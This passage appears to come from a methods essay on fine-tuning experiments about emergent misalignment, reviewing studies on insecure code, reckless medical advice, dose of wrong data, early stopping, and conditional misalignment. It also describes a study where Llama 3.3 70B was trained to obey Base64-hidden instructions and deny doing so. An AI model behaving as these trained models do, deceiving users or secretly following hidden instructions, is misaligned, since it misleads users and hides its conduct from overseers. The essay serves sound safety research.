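Fine-tuning on secure code changed the deception and sentence scores by only 1.4 points, so nearly all of the damage on those tests came from the insecure content. On TruthfulQA, the secure-code model scored 7.5 points higher than the original model. The insecure-code model therefore scored 19.5 points below the secure-code model but only 12.0 below the original. The first figure is the effect of insecure code relative to secure code, and the second is the drop a user would notice. Refusals hardly changed, so a test of refusals alone would have missed the problem.

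Schreiber and Goldstein then trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, most with two random seeds. They defined emergent misalignment as a significant difference between the insecure and secure versions of a model. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed it with both seeds, and three more showed it with one. For Llama 3.1 70B, the difference on a ten-point scale was 0.99 with one seed and 2.06 with the other. The gap between those two results is about as large as the entire effect in Qwen3-235B. Two seeds are enough to show that a single run is unreliable, but too few to estimate how much runs vary.

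The low count may be due more to the insecure code than to the models. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 became misaligned. Medical advice is closer to the test questions, many of which concern harm and safety. Li and colleagues also found that misalignment was strongest on prompts that the original model represented as similar to the training data. The rank correlation between distance from the training data and harmfulness averaged −0.73.

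Control runs on secure code suggest that models with better initial alignment were more sensitive to fine-tuning on either kind of code, rather than especially vulnerable to corrupt data. These models lost more alignment when trained on insecure code (r = −0.60), but initial alignment did not significantly predict the difference between the insecure and secure runs (r = −0.15). That difference can be zero even when both runs do serious damage, so an experimenter should always report the control's own change from the untouched model as well.

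Domingues and colleagues made the broadest comparison, with eight open models and 13 harmful or incorrect datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they trained a control on the same prompts with good answers. They tested eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, on subjects outside the training data, and measured the change in each as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

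Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

Here r is the rate of bad behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate after. A rise from 10% to 28% gives 0.18/0.90, or 0.2. This measure averaged 0.233 after fine-tuning on the bad datasets and −0.023 after fine-tuning on their controls. Average capability fell by 1.36 points after the bad data and rose by 0.14 after the good data. With these fairly gentle training settings, wrong content clearly changed behaviour but lowered general capability by only about 1.5 points relative to the good data.

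The remaining dataset was insecure code, and its secure-code control used different prompts. Ministral 3 14B shifted by 0.275 after training on secure code, while no other control run produced a shift above 0.090. Part of the change after training on insecure code may therefore come from training on any code, secure or not. Each model was trained only once on each dataset, so chance could also have contributed.

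If a model shows no damage, the experimenter should check that the training worked. Qwen3.8-27B had an average shift of only 0.001, but this may be because it learned little from the training, not because it resists corrupt data. After training on a dataset of invented facts, it invented no more than before, even on the 23 test questions about inventing facts that remained after the subject filter. Five of the other models shifted by more than 0.6 on those questions. Domingues and colleagues suspect that LoRA had little effect on Qwen3.8-27B because its unusual architecture left many layers partly untrained. In an experiment on sums, this check means confirming that the model gives the wrong answers it was trained on before concluding that they did no harm.

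Automatic judges can also misclassify capability loss as misalignment. In one informal test, a model fine-tuned to write database queries answered ordinary questions with queries, and a judge labeled the replies misaligned. A model that answers "43" to every question could receive the same label.

### A control with the wrong starting loss

An informal experiment from 2025 shows how easily a sensible control can be mismatched. The experimenter fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano on 200 everyday questions with harmless answers that involved excrement, such as naming dog droppings as something found on a pavement. The model then occasionally gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, including advice to mix household cleaning products. A control model trained on the same questions with normal answers gave fewer harmful answers.

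The two runs used the same questions and settings, but the loss fell from about 6 nats to near 1 on the odd answers, and from about 3 to near 1 on the normal ones. The model therefore had much more to learn from the odd answers. The experimenter acknowledged that the difference in harmful behaviour could come from the subject of the answers or from the amount of learning.

Someone else then rewrote the odd answers in mystical language, for instance describing a farmer spreading manure as "consciousness fertilizing itself as earth". These answers started with an even higher loss, about 7 nats, but led to less misalignment than the originals. This is some evidence that surprise isn't the whole explanation, though it is only one more informal run, and the new answers also differed in tone.

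### Damage that appears after the task is learned

Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints every few updates to see whether misalignment developed along with the task. They measured progress on the task by how far a score for code security had fallen:

progress = (initial score − current score) / (initial score − final score)

If the security score starts at 90 and ends at 30, a checkpoint that scores 34 has made 93% of the progress (56 of 60 points). In the seven runs with emergent misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the task by the last checkpoint before a significant difference from the secure run appeared. One DeepSeek-V3.1 run reached this point after eight of 40 updates, with 93.3% of the task learned. One Qwen3-235B run reached it after 12 updates, with 75.1% learned.

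This suggests that early stopping can avoid much of the damage from insecure code while keeping most of what the model learned (at least 90% in five of the seven runs). But the selected checkpoints may be less safe than they seem, because a difference that isn't statistically significant can still be real. Choosing the latest checkpoint without a significant difference also favours checkpoints where the measured gap was small by chance.

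Early stopping did not prevent misalignment in the models trained on medical advice. Misalignment appeared after 38.6% of the progress on average, and no run could avoid it while keeping 90% of the task performance. Overtraining therefore fits as an explanation for the insecure code better than for the medical data.

The same analysis would help with the addition files. Suppose the "43" run is no worse than the "42" run when it first gives "43" reliably, but 12 points worse at the end. Then the extra loss from training on the wrong answer depends on the length of the run, which a comparison only at the end would not show.

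### Varying the share of wrong data

If wrong answers cause the damage, more of them should usually do more harm. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, with between 10% and 90% of each set wrong. The data covered code, finance, health and law, and a model graded the fine-tuned models' answers to 100 questions in each subject. The table gives the results for obviously wrong data, with poor and dangerous answers counted together as "problem answers".

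| Share of wrong data | Problem answers, code | Problem answers, finance | Excellent answers, finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 49 | 84 | 2 |
| 75% | 29 | 57 | 6 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 17 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 14 |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 16 |
| No fine-tuning | 4 | 0 | 89 |

Problem answers rose steeply with the share of incorrect data. But with 10% incorrect data, the code model gave no more problem answers than the untouched model did, although the abstract states that even 10% to 25% incorrect data dramatically degrades performance in the subject.

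The last column may explain the contradiction. Excellent finance answers fell from 89 to between 14 and 17, and the drop hardly changed when the share of wrong data was cut from 50% to 10%. It therefore probably has another cause, such as a plainer style in all the training answers. Fine-tuning a model on 100% correct data would settle this, but Ouyang and colleagues used the original model, without fine-tuning, for that point on their graphs. Their results can show the effect of adding more wrong data, but can't separate the effect of a little wrong data from the effect of fine-tuning.

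The misalignment results are harder to use. The code models gave no harmful answers to general questions, whatever share of their training data was wrong, unlike the GPT-4o model of Betley and colleagues. The misalignment tables for finance and health have identical figures throughout, so at least one is probably a copying error.

In a dose test on sums, replacing a tenth of the answers in the "42" file with "43" raises the answer entropy from zero to 0.47 bits. The same question now has two answers, so the loss can no longer reach zero. It is better to use many different sums, each with one fixed answer, and vary how many of those answers are wrong. In a file of fixed size, lowering the share of wrong answers also lowers their number. A second series could keep 600 wrong examples and add different amounts of correct data to test whether the number or the share matters.

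Mixing in good data can also hide a problem without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models trained on mixtures of insecure code and well-behaved conversations. Such models can seem normal on ordinary questions but still misbehave when the prompt resembles the bad training data, for example when a question is placed inside a web application template. A dose test should therefore include some prompts that look like the corrupt examples, which for the sums could be reasoning problems that open with "What is".

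### A repair needs a control too

A 2026 experiment on lie detection illustrates what can go wrong when an experimenter tries to show that a special treatment removes a trained behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to obey instructions hidden in the user's message in Base64, which encodes text as letters and digits, and to deny doing so. The model obeyed about 81% of the hidden instructions and almost never admitted to them.

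The researchers then gave the model honesty training, which taught it to admit factual mistakes. When asked about hidden instructions, it confessed in 58.5% of conversations that contained one, up from 0.6%. But it obeyed only about 8% of the hidden instructions after this training, so most of its confessions were to something it had not done. It also confessed in 27.7% of conversations that contained no hidden instruction.

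Ordinary fine-tuning had much the same effect on the hidden behaviour as honesty training. After training on 500 examples from Alpaca, which have nothing to do with honesty or secrets, the rate of obedience fell from 81.8% to about 8%. The disappearance of the behaviour after honesty training was therefore little evidence of an effect specific to that training. A model may easily forget a behaviour it recently learned from a narrow dataset. A false belief trained into another model lasted somewhat better, and its rate fell from 77% to 29% after Alpaca training.

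A proposed fix for the damage from the "43" file should be tested the same way. If training on corrected sums restores the model's reasoning, another damaged copy should receive the same number of updates on ordinary text. The result is evidence for the corrected sums in particular only if the model trained on them recovers more than that copy. Recovery also doesn't show that corruption caused the damage, since abilities that a model merely stopped using after harmless training can return in the same way.

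### What each pattern of results permits

The conclusions in the table depend on several runs of each kind, the same test questions for every model, and a check that training worked. They apply only to the model and settings tested.

| Result | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| The "42" and "43" runs lose about the same amount | The loss comes from something the files share; any extra cost of wrongness is smaller than the experiment could detect |
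| "43" loses more than "42" at every learning rate | The wrong answers did more damage, through falsehood, surprise or both |
| "43" loses more than "42", but no more than "XLII" | Surprise is enough to explain the extra loss |
| "43" loses more than both "42" and "XLII" | Something beyond starting loss matters, and falsehood is a plausible cause |
| The gap between "43" and "42" closes at equal KL | The extra damage came with extra movement; wrongness may have caused that movement |
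| Shuffled answers do more damage than a plus-1 rule | Unpredictability may add to the harm; the difference is not a measure of wrongness |
| Wrong sums lower only the mathematics score | The model may be applying the trained error; there is no evidence of a general loss |
| "43" falls behind "42" only late in training | The cost depends on the length of the run, and stopping earlier might avoid it |
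| "43" does no damage, but the model still answers "42" | None, because the model did not learn the wrong answer |
| A special repair works no better than ordinary text | The damage is reversible, but the repair has no demonstrated advantage |
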